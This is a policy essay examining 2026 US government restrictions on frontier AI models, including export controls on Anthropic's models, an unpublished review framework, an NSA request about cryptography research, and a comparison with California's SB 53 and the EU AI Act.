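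The procedure was poor, however serious the danger was. In 1998, WTO judges criticised the United States for turning away shrimp exporters without a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday without specific details of the danger, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to.

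The legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends private letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, export law is a strained fit for access to a model, and in 2025 the administration had cancelled the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Anthropic would have had difficulty suing, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law that courts ordinarily use to review agencies.

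On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers, whose constituents had also lost access without being accused of anything, called this power a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI.

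### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The feud made many people suspect that the June order was another act of retaliation. The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against that, at least as the whole explanation. The government was on much better terms with OpenAI but still asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so on 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July. However, the government made a request of OpenAI before its launch, but imposed a ban on Anthropic after its launch. If Anthropic really had refused a request to pause, that would explain the difference without any grudge.

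OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It had also just seen what might happen to a company that refused. Kessler made the threat nearly explicit when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A White House official still denied that the government approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

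Officials completed the framework in early August and discussed it with company executives, but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. That probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. A government worried only about hacking would have more reason to review open models before release, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. The exemption makes more sense if officials think open models are still too weak to matter, or want them to compete with Chinese ones. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

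### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they might with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

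OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used encryption. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. Three days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause. The public therefore cannot be sure what the government requested or whether the request was justified.

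The NSA's jobs of securing communications and spying on them conflict here, and either would give it a reason to want a pause. It might hope to give banks time to change their encryption, or to keep a weakness for its own spying. Its public warning in December, which included instructions for moving to the newer standards, suggests the protective motive, because every organisation that follows the instructions becomes harder to spy on.

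The US National Security Agency's past gives reasons for both suspicion and trust. In the 1970s it advised IBM on a national encryption standard, and critics suspected it of planting a hidden weakness. Around 1990 outside researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known of the method and kept it secret at the agency's request. But the agency had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, which made the encryption easier to break by trying every key. In 2013 leaked documents indicated that the agency had put a weakness into a later standard. In each case, it took outsiders many years to learn what the agency had done.

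Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and defenders cannot repair a weakness they have not found. The joint statement supports this argument, since two companies had found weaknesses independently and a third could too. A short pause could still help if banks and governments used it to upgrade, but it would do little good if they waited for proof of the danger, because pausing the research would keep that danger hidden.

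### Laws with published thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

| | US federal practice in 2026 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
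| Models covered | Those that pass a classified hacking test | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others under listed criteria |
| Main duties | Voluntary access before release | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents |
| Power over a release | Export controls imposed by letter | None | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
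| Penalties | Civil and financial penalties under export law | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Chance to object | Private talks with officials | The state must prove its case in court | A hearing, reassessment and appeal to EU courts |

A developer can calculate in advance whether either law applies to it, and so can its competitors, which makes favouritism easier to spot. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a small model trained for hacking could fall below both thresholds. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate further models, though a developer can then dispute the designation.

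The comparison is too favorable to the two laws in one respect. SB 53 gives California no power to withdraw a model, so state officials cannot misuse that power, but they also could not have stopped Fable 5 if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the federal government feared. The European law is closer to what the United States did in June, but it excludes military and national security uses, where governments are most tempted to act in secret.

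### Speed and secrecy against favouritism

A jailbreak can spread online within hours, and officials may have to act before they know how serious it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that attackers could use the jailbreak to do $20 billion of damage a week, and that withdrawing the model costs its users $500 million a week. The expected damage is $1 billion a week, so officials should withdraw the model even though the alarm is probably false. If a week of tests lowers the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $200 million a week and they should restore the model. Urgency can therefore justify an order without a hearing, but less so as evidence comes in.

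Officials also have good reason to keep some details secret. If they published their tests, developers could train models to pass them, and a published jailbreak would help attackers. Risks change quickly, and a legislature might need years to revise a threshold. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", but he compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime.

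Critics come from both left and right. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. It objects that a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including control over a model's answers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published as soon as Trump signed the order, predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory. These are mostly warnings about what the system allows, and none proves that officials have used it this way.

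Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review and allow Congress to override the restriction. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent law, and its draft bill would give a court the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a general threshold, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them. Appeals need not expose secrets either, because American judges already read classified evidence in private when foreign companies challenge sanctions, and they could read a jailbreak report the same way.
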